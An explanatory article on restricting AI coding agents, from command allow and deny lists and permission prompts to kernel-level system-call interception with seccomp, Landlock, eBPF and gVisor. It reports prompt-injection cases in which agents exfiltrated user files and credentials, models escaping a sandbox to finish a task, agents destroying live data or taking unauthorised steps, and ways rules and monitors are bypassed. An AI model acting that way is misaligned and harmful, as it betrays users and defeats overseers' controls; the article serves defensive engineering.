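# Blocking commands and detecting resource loops in AI agents by intercepting system calls

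## How an agent's decision becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Programmers use agents to write code, run tests and clean up afterwards, which requires running commands on a real machine. This access also lets an agent delete the wrong files, start programs that never end, or repeat a resource-intensive step for hours. Engineers try to limit these risks with controls that work while the agent runs, including rules about commands, checks on the requests that programs make to the operating system, caps on memory and processor time, and detectors for repetition and other odd behaviour. A control's position between the model's output and the change on a disk or a server largely determines what it can catch.

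### From text to tool call

A language model produces text and relies on the software around it, called the harness, to do things like open files. In Anthropic's description of its coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, which supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the agent loop.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete old build output in a folder named `build`. Deleting the folder does no harm because a compiler generated the files and can generate them again. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces a tool call from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It contains the name of a tool ("shell"), a command, the folder to run it in and an identifier. The tool also accepts a time limit. For the build folder, the command would be `rm -rf build`. `rm` is the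 standard Unix program for removing files, `-r` makes it remove a folder and everything inside, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts.

Nothing has happened to the disk yet. According to OpenAI, the model only proposes shell commands, and a separate program runs them and returns the output. Developers who build their own harness write that program themselves. OpenAI's *Local shell* advises them to run every command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, or to check it first against strict lists of permitted and forbidden commands.

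### From the shell to the kernel

The harness passes the command to a shell, a program such as bash that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. Most of an agent's work on the machine goes through the shell. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 software tasks and found that shell commands took 81% of the time spent running tools with one model and 99% with another.

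A process is a running program with its own memory. To run `rm`, the shell usually first makes a copy of itself, as Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* describes. The copy is the child process and the original is its parent. The child then replaces the program it is running with `rm`, as Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* describes. The harness started the shell and the shell started `rm`, so together they form a small process tree. A command that compiles a large program can start hundreds of processes several levels down, even if none of them appear in the text of the tool call.

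`rm` cannot access the disk directly either. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes and network connections, and every other program must make a system call to use them. The Linux man page *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred of these calls, including ones to open a file, start a program or connect to a server. Duplicating and replacing the shell also took system calls. The calls for deleting a file are `unlink` and `unlinkat`.

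One short command can produce dozens of system calls. Jain (2009), in *Correct semantics in rm -rf ?*, posted the 37 calls that an old version of `rm` made while trying to remove a folder with one empty folder inside. Nearly all were housekeeping, such as opening the folders, listing their contents and moving between them. Only two attempted a deletion. The kernel rejected the first because that call was meant for files and the target was a folder. The second removed the inner folder. When `rm` listed the outer folder again, the inner one still appeared. `rm` failed to open it and quit, leaving the outer folder in place. An unusual file system was probably to blame, and on an ordinary Linux machine `rm` would remove both folders.

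The kernel already checks each deletion. According to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, the call returns zero if it succeeds and an error code if it fails, for instance because the process's user account has no right to change the folder containing the file. This check depends on the account, not on whether a person or a model chose the command, so an agent running under the programmer's account can delete whatever the programmer can.

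Many harnesses limit what an agent can access by starting its processes in a container. A container is a group of processes with its own set of files, processes and network connections, provided by the kernel, so the group cannot see most of the machine. Containers usually share the host machine's kernel, whereas a virtual machine isolates processes further by running its own. Neither protects a folder that the user has opened to the agent, and `build` would normally be in such a folder.

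When `rm` succeeds, it prints nothing and exits with status zero. The harness collects the output and includes it in the model's next input. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls according to Bolin, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another request. If the command is refused, the model receives "permission denied" in the same way and may well try something else. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, which is one reason to be wary of any control that blocks one way of reaching a result but leaves others open.

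### Where a control can stand

The earliest place to intervene is the model's own text. Developers can train the model to avoid destructive commands, instruct it to avoid them, or run a second model to check what it writes. Anthropic says these measures shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. Attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 had a low success rate on a benchmark of planted instructions, but that won't deter an attacker who can keep trying. They succeeded about 0.1% of the time at the first attempt and about 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

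The agent then makes a tool call. The harness receives the full command and can refuse it, run it or ask the user. However, the command is only a description of the action. `rm -rf build` shows that `build` will be deleted, but a command that runs a script called `cleanup` reveals very little about what the script will delete.

By the time a program makes a system call, the agent's command has become a specific request to the kernel, such as deleting a file. Linux can check the request at this point, chiefly with seccomp and eBPF, and it no longer matters whether the deletion came from `rm`, a script or a compiled program. However, the kernel receives only a request to remove one name from one folder, without the programmer's instruction or the model's reasons.

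When an action sends traffic outside the machine, a filter at the network connection can restrict that traffic to approved addresses, but harmful traffic can still go to an approved address. In one case Anthropic describes, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. The service was an approved address, so the filter worked as intended when it let the agent connect, but the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

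The last place to block an action is the remote service. Whether a service carries out a request depends largely on a credential, such as a password, key or token, that it accepts as proof of who is asking. If an agent holds a credential with the right to delete, the deletion happens on someone else's computer, and the local kernel handles only the network traffic. Agents have destroyed live data in this way. A read-only credential would have stopped them at the service, even if the local controls had allowed the command.

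### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin. Users can do damage through malice or carelessness, for example by telling the agent to run a destructive command they do not understand. The model can take a harmful step that nobody asked for. Outsiders can attack by conventional means or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a project's README file. According to Anthropic, stronger models misread situations less often than weaker ones but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

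These origins mix in practice. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in a controlled exercise, tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. That figure is for one well-made prompt and is not a general failure rate. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a control that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not have caught it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case, such as blocking access to the credentials file and the outside address.

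Much of the appeal of control at the system call is that the kernel receives the same request to delete a folder whether the cause was a user's carelessness, a model's error or a planted instruction. A rule that forbids the deletion blocks it in all three cases, but it also blocks a programmer who wants the folder deleted.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), reporting for a panel of specialists in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, pointed out that barriers around the machine do nothing against a malicious user who already has legitimate access. An agent is in much the same position, because it already has access to the machine and its job is to run programs.

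The panel based its answer on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson illustrates the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* applies the idea to operating systems, where the monitor typically checks system calls.

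Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can remove it.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

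The third requirement, that the checking mechanism be small enough to verify, is the hardest to meet. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended this restriction whenever the operating system acted for that program. That left any checking to the operating system, which at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was far too big to verify. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code, so a check inside it meets the third requirement only if we trust most of the kernel without verifying it. Anderson doubted that hiring experts to try to break in could replace verification, because the system's security is still unknown if they fail. At the time, no such team was known to have failed. Likewise, a control for agents that has stopped every attack in a test may still be insecure.

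Current agents fall short of the second requirement. Codex's sandbox covers its built-in shell tool, but tools from MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect an agent to other services, run outside it and, as Bolin notes, must provide their own protection. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run an attacker's code before the user had answered the prompt about whether to trust the folder. Claude Code also uses a process outside the sandbox to decide whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead it to exempt one.

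Even a perfect monitor would enforce only its policy, the rules someone has written for what the agent may do. If the policy lets the agent change anything in the project folder, the agent can delete `build` and also the source code next to it. Anderson also assumed in 1972 that the system knows on whose behalf a program runs. This is less clear when an agent has just read a stranger's web page, because it may be following instructions from that page.

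### Before, during and after

A reference monitor works by mediation, which means it checks each action before it takes effect and prevents the ones it refuses. If the kernel refuses the `unlinkat` call, the folder is still there. The drawback is that a person or program has to decide immediately, and wrong refusals block useful work. People are not very good at making these decisions. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as they had to answer more of them.

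Other controls stop an action after it has begun. A user can interrupt it, or a time limit can run out. Anthropic's experienced users let actions through without review about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupt more often. Linux can also freeze or kill a whole group of processes together, as Zheng and colleagues describe, so that no child process keeps running. This is often good enough for a runaway computation, since the loss stops growing when the process stops, but interrupting a deletion can leave half a folder. Claude Code keeps restore points, but according to Anthropic, restoring one does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already edited that file with its editing tools in the same conversation.

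Logs and alerts come last, and they prevent nothing by themselves. They help people find the cause and change the rules, but only if the record looks wrong to the reader, and often it looks normal. Anthropic notes that after a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log contains a successful, authorised call.

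## Banning commands by their text

The simplest control on an agent is a list of command rules. Each rule allows a command, refuses it or refers it to a human, based only on the command's text. The harness applies the rules after the model makes a tool call and before the shell receives the command, so a refused command never starts. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, adding `Bash(rm *)` to the deny list blocks commands that begin with `rm`, because the asterisk matches any text.

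### How a harness applies a rule

Suppose an agent has to run a project's tests and then delete the old build output. It sends `npm test && rm -rf build`, where `&&` makes the shell run the deletion only if the tests pass. The user has allowed `npm test *` and wants Claude Code to ask before running `rm *`.

Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are user-supplied programs that inspect tool calls. A hook can refuse a command, but according to Anthropic its approval doesn't override a rule that refuses or asks. Claude Code then splits the line at `&&` into `npm test` and `rm -rf build`. It also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout 30`, which limits how long a command may run but doesn't change what it does. It compares each part with the rules that refuse, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. The tests match the allow rule and the deletion matches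 the ask rule, so Claude Code prompts the user. Without the split, the allow rule would have let the deletion through, because the whole line begins with `npm test`.

Because of this order, users can't make a narrow exception to a broad refusal. Someone who refuses `rm *`, for example, can't then allow `rm -rf build`.

Codex matches its rules against the list of words in a command. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that a rule names the first few words, and the command has to begin with exactly those. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, fails to match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Users can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule, which seems wise because a pattern can easily miss commands it was meant to match.

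Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators such as `&&`. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex checks it as a single call to the shell. OpenAI calls this conservative. That is true for permissions, because a rule that allows one harmless command can't approve a complicated script containing it. The approach is weaker for prohibitions, because a rule that forbids a command doesn't match a larger script containing it either. Claude Code applies prohibitions to commands nested inside loops and similar structures. When it can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only and asks the user.

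The two products also use rules for different purposes. Codex's rules, which OpenAI still labels experimental, control which commands may run outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, so by default Codex could delete `build` without a prompt.

### Allowlists and denylists

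A denylist blocks the commands it lists and allows all others, so a command that nobody thought of in advance will run, and it can destroy someone's files. An allowlist would block that command because it allows only what it lists. A gap in an allowlist usually wastes time, either through a false denial (the refusal of an action that was harmless and needed) or by making the agent wait for a human.

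Claude Code combines an allowlist with a denylist. Its built-in allowlist covers commands that only read, such as `ls` for listing a folder and `grep` for searching text. Users can add other commands to allow or refuse, and a human or an automatic approver decides on the rest.

An entry on an allowlist often permits more than it appears to. After the attack in which an agent uploaded a user's files through an approved address, Anthropic began to treat each entry on its address list as granting access to everything reachable through it, instead of treating the list as a filter on destinations. Similarly, allowing an agent to run `python` lets it do anything a Python program can do, including deleting files.

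Many users write allowlists that refuse very little in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule covering a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

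### Where the text runs out

Many programs have both harmless and harmful uses. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete what it finds. Claude Code treats `find` as read-only unless the command uses options that delete files, write files or run other programs. It also prompts for approval when a `find` command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might expand the wildcard into one of those options. Somebody has to work out this much detail for every program on the list.

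A harmful `rm` command can have the same options as a harmless one. `rm -rf build` and a command that deletes the source code differ only in the folder name, and which `build` gets deleted depends on the shell's current folder. Sometimes the relevant fact is stored outside the machine. Anthropic points out that the same `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, can be routine or a leak depending on whether that repository is private or public.

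Rules that try to constrain the rest of the command tend to fail. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub with the program `curl`. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address, so the user gets a prompt for a download they had meant to allow.

A ban on one program also fails to block others with the same effect. An agent that is refused `rm` can still delete a file in other ways, including from any general-purpose programming language. Anthropic says a refusal covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code can close some small gaps. On Windows, for example, it translates the common short names of PowerShell commands before matching, so a ban on `Remove-Item` also covers its short names. This works because the short names are few and known, whereas nobody has a complete list of the programs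 that can delete a file.

Scripts are the hardest case because the command that runs a script needn't mention the deletion. Claude Code's rules for protecting particular files cover its own editing tools and shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens files itself. Tools can also hide a deletion. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a tool that checked a proposed code change, as its description said, but also deleted a system file. The tool call contained no text that a rule against deletion could match. A user can block all scripts and unknown tools, but a programming agent is of little use if it can't run programs.

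### AgentSpec

Command rules needn't be limited to patterns of words. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule against unsupervised deletion, assembled from components in their paper, would look like this:

```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
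end
```

The rule is triggered when the agent is about to run Python code. Its condition, `is_destructive_cmd`, is a short function that returns true if the code contains a destructive command such as `rm`, in which case the user is asked. Other possible responses are to stop the task, carry out a preset action, or have the model reconsider.

A rule is a triple (η, P, E) of a triggering event, a set of conditions and a sequence of responses. When η occurs, the responses follow if p(u, τ) is true for every condition p in P, where u is the user's instruction and τ is the record of the agent's states and actions so far. Unlike `Bash(rm *)`, a condition can therefore depend on what the user asked for and what the agent did ten steps earlier.

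How much this helps depends on the functions people write. In the paper's example for code, one condition checks whether a program contacts an address missing from an approved list, and another checks whether it outputs anything. Both search the program's source text, so they have the same problems as other text matching. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing data through the program would be more accurate.

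AgentSpec reports, in an early evaluation of its own rules, that they stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. The test used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories, with 58 runs between them, in which the rules flagged nothing. The researchers inspected the code from those runs and found that it lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. They also reviewed the flagged programs and let another 58 proceed as harmless.

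The agent declined all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the test did not show whether the rule for that category works. Many of the other categories concern bugs in code, such as a badly chosen random seed, and have little to do with dangerous commands.

Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, which makes a high score easier to get. They measured false denials for a simulated household robot, whose success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, but not for ordinary programming work. When Joos and Pradel later ran AgentSpec on programming tasks, 28.82% of their 340 attacks succeeded. In runs without attacks, 25.87% of harmless tool calls failed because one rule refused any use of Python.

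The rules at least add little delay. Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds, against an average of 25 seconds for the agent's whole run. The rules may also become easier to write. OpenAI's o1 model, given a tenth of the risky cases as examples, wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. It missed some cases because it had listed the sensitive files and folders from its examples and left out similar ones.

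### Asking a human

When a command matches no rule, agents have traditionally asked the user. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user sees the command and can approve it once, refuse it, or approve it and stop further prompts of that kind. The last option saves a new allow rule, so a user can build up a long allowlist one click at a time. In its strictest setting, `untrusted`, Codex runs only known-safe reading commands without asking. By default, it asks before letting the agent leave the sandbox, for instance to use the network. With `never`, it asks nothing and relies on the sandbox.

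The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in May 2026 had risen to 97% by August. A rate this high is often a sign of approval fatigue, where people stop reading what they approve, but it could also mean that most of the commands were fine. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved about 99% of the requests it received. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7.

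Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic approver. Even so, the gap between the testers and the approver is very large, and the decline in refusals over a session is consistent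 with fatigue.

One response is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's May figures include an 84% reduction in prompts from running commands in a sandbox, which *Beyond permission prompts* reports from the company's internal usage. Fewer prompts might help people pay more attention to those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure that, or how many harmful actions happened before or after the change. Because the sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder, many of the missing prompts would have been about changes there, including deletions. A user who still wants to be asked before deletions can write a specific ask rule for `rm`, which applies even in the sandbox.

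The other response is to let a language model approve commands. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for several plans in August 2026. Most user rules still apply first, but Claude Code suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any `python` command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the model's check.

Anthropic reported in May that this approver caught about 83% of overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes to be helpful but that the user didn't authorise. The figure matches a test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but that test used only 52 real actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 91%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test doesn't measure how the approver handles harmful actions that nobody noticed. It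 also doesn't measure resistance to attackers. The approver wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", and the approver accepted this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The care matters because the testers in Anthropic's own experiment missed about six in seven dangerous commands.

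## Intercepting system calls

A script has to make a system call to the kernel for each file it deletes, even if the command that runs the script doesn't mention deletion. Linux lets other software intercept these calls. The mechanisms differ in how much of the call they can read, whether they act before the deletion, how they can respond and how much they slow programs down.

Suppose an agent may change anything in the folder `/work/app` but must not delete a customer database, `/work/data/customers.db`. The agent runs a faulty cleanup script, which makes a system call to delete the database. The script runs under the programmer's account, so the kernel's ordinary permission check would allow the deletion.

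### What the kernel receives

To make a system call, a program puts a number identifying the call into one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and up to six arguments into others. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, `unlink` is number 87 and takes one argument. This argument is a pointer, meaning the address in the program's memory where the file's name begins. The request looks something like this:

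```
call number   87 (unlink)
argument 1    0x7ffd3a10c2e0
```

The kernel copies the name from that address into its own memory, follows it folder by folder to the file, checks permissions and removes the file's entry from its folder. A check at the start of this sequence has access to only two numbers, while one just before the removal has access to the file itself.

A supervising program could read the file's name from the script's memory, but the name might change afterwards. A process can have several threads that run at the same time and share its memory, so one thread could ask to delete a harmless file and another could overwrite the name after the supervisor reads it but before the kernel copies it. An attacker's code might exploit this time-of-check to time-of-use race, but a buggy cleanup script won't.

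### ptrace and Systrace

Debuggers on Linux control other programs through ptrace. According to the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)*, the kernel can stop a traced process just before each system call and again when the call finishes. While the process is stopped, the controlling program, or tracer, can read and change its memory and registers.

In the example, the tracer finds the call number 87, follows the pointer and reads the path `/work/data/customers.db`. It can then change the call number to -1, which makes the kernel skip the call, and return an error to the script. The database is not deleted, and the script behaves as if the kernel had denied the call.

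ptrace stops a process twice per call, so the old version of `rm` that made 37 calls to try to remove a nearly empty folder would have stopped 74 times, with a switch to the tracer and back each time. The tracer also has to track whether each stop comes before or after a call, because the two look the same. If the tracer crashes, the kernel by default releases the processes it was tracing, and most of them keep running unsupervised. A safety control shouldn't fail this way, but a tracer can ask the kernel to kill the processes instead. ptrace also has the race over the file name, since the tracer reads the name from memory that other threads may be able to change.

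Systrace, a tool by Niels Provos that OpenBSD adopted in 2002, was an early attempt to build a sandbox entirely from checks on system calls. Its policies listed the calls a program could make, and it could also check their parameters. If a program made a call its policy didn't cover, Systrace could show the call to the user and offer to extend the policy. Once the policy was complete, Systrace could refuse all other calls without prompting the user. Users of coding agents now build allowlists similarly, but they approve commands instead of system calls.

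In 2007 the security researcher Robert Watson analysed race conditions in several tools of this kind, including Systrace. NetBSD removed Systrace at the end of that year because of unfixed implementation problems, and OpenBSD replaced it in 2016 with `pledge`, a simpler mechanism.

### seccomp

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in January 2005 so that people could safely run strangers' calculations on their computers. Linux adopted it that March. The original version is now called strict mode. It lets a thread read from and write to files that are already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. The kernel kills the thread if it makes any other system call. Strict mode would prevent a script from deleting the database, but it would also prevent it from opening files or starting programs, so it is useless for an agent's shell. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, strict mode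 suits number-crunching programs that have to run untrusted code. In 2009 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, doubted that anybody used seccomp.

Filter mode, which reached ordinary PCs with Linux 3.5 in 2012, made seccomp much more useful. A process gives the kernel a short program of up to 4,096 instructions, and the kernel runs this filter whenever the process makes a system call. A filter to protect the database might work like this:

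```
if the processor type is unexpected:      kill the process
if the call is unlink or unlinkat:        return "Operation not permitted"
otherwise:                                allow
```

The filter receives the call number, a code for the processor type, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the six raw arguments. It can't read the memory a pointer refers to, so it can detect that the script is trying to delete something but can't tell `customers.db` from a file in `build`. Comparing the pointer with a known address wouldn't help, because the same name can be anywhere in memory. The filter above protects the database by refusing every deletion, including the harmless ones the agent needs.

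This restriction at least protects filters from the race over file names. The kernel has its own copy of the numbers in the registers, so another thread can't change them after the check. Filters work well when a number is enough to decide whether to block a call, for instance to forbid loading new code into the kernel.

#### What a filter can answer

A filter can allow a call with or without logging it, return an error, send the process a signal, pass the call to another program, or kill the thread or the whole process. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result.

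The filter's writer can make a blocked call return any error code. Korchagin's *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code* shows a filter that makes a call for reading the operating system's name fail with "Network is down". An agent's model reads the error message, so a misleading one could lead it to waste several steps trying to repair the network.

Korchagin, writing for the internet company Cloudflare, recommends killing the process instead of returning an error. Linux has several calls that read a file, for example, and a program that gets an error from one can try another. Killing the process ends those attempts, but an agent's harness reports that the command died, and the model can then run a different one. A filter for agents therefore has to cover all the equivalent calls, whether it kills the process or returns an error.

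#### Installing a filter

The harness has to start a child process that installs the filter on itself and then switches to running the shell, because a process can't impose a filter on another process that is already running. Every process the shell starts inherits the filter and keeps it when switching to a different program. A process can add filters if the existing ones allow it, but it can't remove any. One installation therefore covers the whole process tree of a tool call. An ordinary user's process can install a filter once it gives up the ability to gain privileges by running programs such as `sudo`.

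The Linux manual page strongly recommends allowlists over denylists, because a denylist needs an update whenever Linux gains a dangerous new call. It also lists several ways in which filters can surprise their writers:

- Call numbers differ between processor types, and some processors accept more than one numbering. A filter that checks only the usual one can miss a call.
- Programs usually make system calls through a standard library, which may use a different call from the one its function is named after. The library function `open`, for example, switched from the call `open` to `openat` in a 2017 release.
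- A few calls, such as asking for the time, often run without entering the kernel, and then the filter has no effect on them.
- A filter can break a program in a rarely used part of its code that nobody tested.

The last of these is a particular problem for programming agents, which run whatever compilers and test tools a project needs, so nobody can test a strict allowlist against all of them in advance.

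### Passing the call to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can pass the decision to another process, called the supervisor. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel holds the call without carrying it out and sends the supervisor the same numbers the filter received. The supervisor can then look up the name in the waiting process's memory, consult other information and reply. AgentBouncer uses this pause to have a language model judge the call.

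The sample program in the manual shows the possible replies. Its supervisor handles requests to create a folder. If the name begins with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the folder itself and reports the result. If the name begins with `./`, it lets the kernel carry out the original call. For any other name, it returns an error and the kernel doesn't create the folder.

In the database example, the supervisor reads `/work/data/customers.db` and returns an error. This refusal is safe because the kernel never carries out the call. Approval is riskier because the kernel reads the name again after the supervisor tells it to continue. If the supervisor approves `/work/app/build/old.o`, another thread may replace that name with the name of the database before the kernel reads it. According to the Linux manual page, the mechanism therefore "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor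 should let a call continue only if the kernel or some other control would block a dangerous version of it.

Despite this warning, a supervisor can still control deletions if it copies the name once, checks the copy and carries out the deletion itself, so that the kernel never rereads the process's memory. The supervisor must reproduce the call correctly, including details such as the process's working folder. It must also handle signals that interrupt the process, since these can invalidate what it has just read. The sandbox also has to stop the process from installing a second filter whose result overrides the request for supervision.

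If the supervisor has died, the call fails with an error. This is safer than ptrace's default, but a supervisor crash may stop much of the agent's work.

### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13 in 2021, checks access after the kernel has worked out which file a request refers to. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes it as a way for any process, even one without special privileges, to restrict itself and its future children. Landlock uses the kernel's security hooks, points where the kernel runs security code before carrying out a sensitive operation.

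The harness first names the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing and removing files. Landlock denies all of these unless a rule allows them in a particular folder. For the example, the harness would do the following:

```
control:   read, write, create, remove
/usr       allow read and execute
/work/app  allow read, write, create, remove
/work/data allow read
```

When the script tries to delete the database, the kernel resolves the name to `/work/data`, finds no rule allowing removal there and returns "Permission denied". Deleting `build` still works. Overwriting the name in memory doesn't help an attacker, because the kernel checks the file it is about to remove.

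The rules also block some workarounds. A script can't move the database to `/work/app` and delete it there, because moving a file out of a folder requires the right to remove files from that folder. Landlock also blocks moves that would give a file more access rights than it had before. A process can't lift the restrictions it has placed on itself, but it can add rulesets, up to a total of 16. An action must then pass all of them as well as the kernel's ordinary checks.

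Landlock can only allow or deny an operation, so it can't prompt a user for approval. It also can't make exceptions to a permission. If the database were directly inside `/work/app`, permission to remove files there would apply to the database too. To protect it, the harness would have to grant removal permission for individual subfolders instead of `/work/app` itself, and then the agent couldn't delete anything directly inside that folder. Moving the database elsewhere would be simpler.

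Landlock can't block some harmful actions. For instance, it can't currently restrict changes to a file's owner or permissions. Its network rules apply to port numbers, not addresses, so they can limit connections to the port for secure web traffic but not to particular websites. Its file rules don't apply to files that were already open when the restrictions began.

How much Landlock covers also depends on the version of Linux. Landlock's first two versions couldn't stop a process from emptying a file, which destroys a database as effectively as deleting it. Salaün advises developers to apply whatever protection the running kernel supports. This makes sense for an application that adds Landlock as an extra layer, but a harness that relies on it to protect a database should probably not start if a necessary restriction is missing.

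### eBPF programs

eBPF lets a privileged user load small programs into the kernel and attach them to events. Before one runs, the kernel verifies that it handles memory safely and will finish. Whether it can prevent a deletion depends on the event it is attached to, as Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*.

#### Security hooks

An eBPF program attached to a security hook runs before the operation completes and can block it by returning an error. For a deletion, the hook gives the program the kernel's record of the file and its folder. The program could recognise the database and block its deletion with "Operation not permitted", while allowing the deletion of `build`.

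eBPF rules can be more specific than Landlock's. For example, they can protect a single file in an otherwise writable folder. They can also apply to the whole machine and record earlier events in tables that several programs share. Galletta's system, BPFence, uses these tables to enforce policies about sequences of events. In one example, a process reads an SSH key, which can give access to other machines, and then connects to the port used for remote logins. If the process then tries to start another program, BPFence blocks the attempt and kills the process. A seccomp filter can't enforce this policy because it doesn't keep a record of earlier calls.

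The example keeps a separate history for each process, which suits a server better than an agent. An agent's shell starts a new process for almost every command, so one process might read the key and another make the connection, even without any attempt to evade the policy. Galletta assumes that attackers don't deliberately split a sequence across processes. For an agent, the history would have to cover the whole process tree or container.

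eBPF also needs privileges that most harnesses don't have. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, only privileged users can attach programs to security hooks. A company could do this on its own servers, but a coding assistant running under a programmer's ordinary account usually can't. The program also has to finish on its own, so it can't hold the deletion while a human decides. Galletta measured the overhead of BPFence and judged it compatible with production use.

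#### Tracepoints

Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel where an eBPF program can record what is happening. Galletta describes them as running after the event, so the program can raise an alert but can't block anything. Linux also has tracepoints at the start of system calls, but the kernel continues with the call whatever the eBPF program returns.

An eBPF program on a tracepoint can report the deletion, and another program can respond by killing the script. Some eBPF programs can also send the kill signal themselves. Even if the signal arrives at the start of the call, the kernel normally acts on it only when the process is about to leave the kernel, and by then a quick operation like a deletion has finished. The signal stops the script from deleting a second file but doesn't save the database. Tracepoints are therefore good for logging and for stopping repeated damage, but a poor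 defence for irreplaceable files.

### gVisor

The controls described so far let the machine's own kernel handle the system calls they allow. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, handles the calls itself. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of the Linux system call interface. Programs inside the sandbox make system calls as they would on Linux, but the Sentry receives them.

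gVisor has two current ways of catching the calls. One uses a seccomp filter that answers each call with a signal, which transfers control to gVisor. The other uses the processor's support for virtual machines. gVisor originally offered a version based on ptrace as well, but its developers replaced that as the default in 2023 and no longer support it.

What happens to the database depends on which files the harness makes available:

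- If it leaves `/work/data` out of the sandbox, the Sentry finds no such file and the deletion fails.
- If it provides the folder as read-only, the Sentry refuses to delete the database.
- If it provides a temporary layer on top of the real files, the database disappears inside the sandbox but remains on the machine.
- If it provides the real folder with permission to write, the Sentry carries out the deletion and the database is lost.

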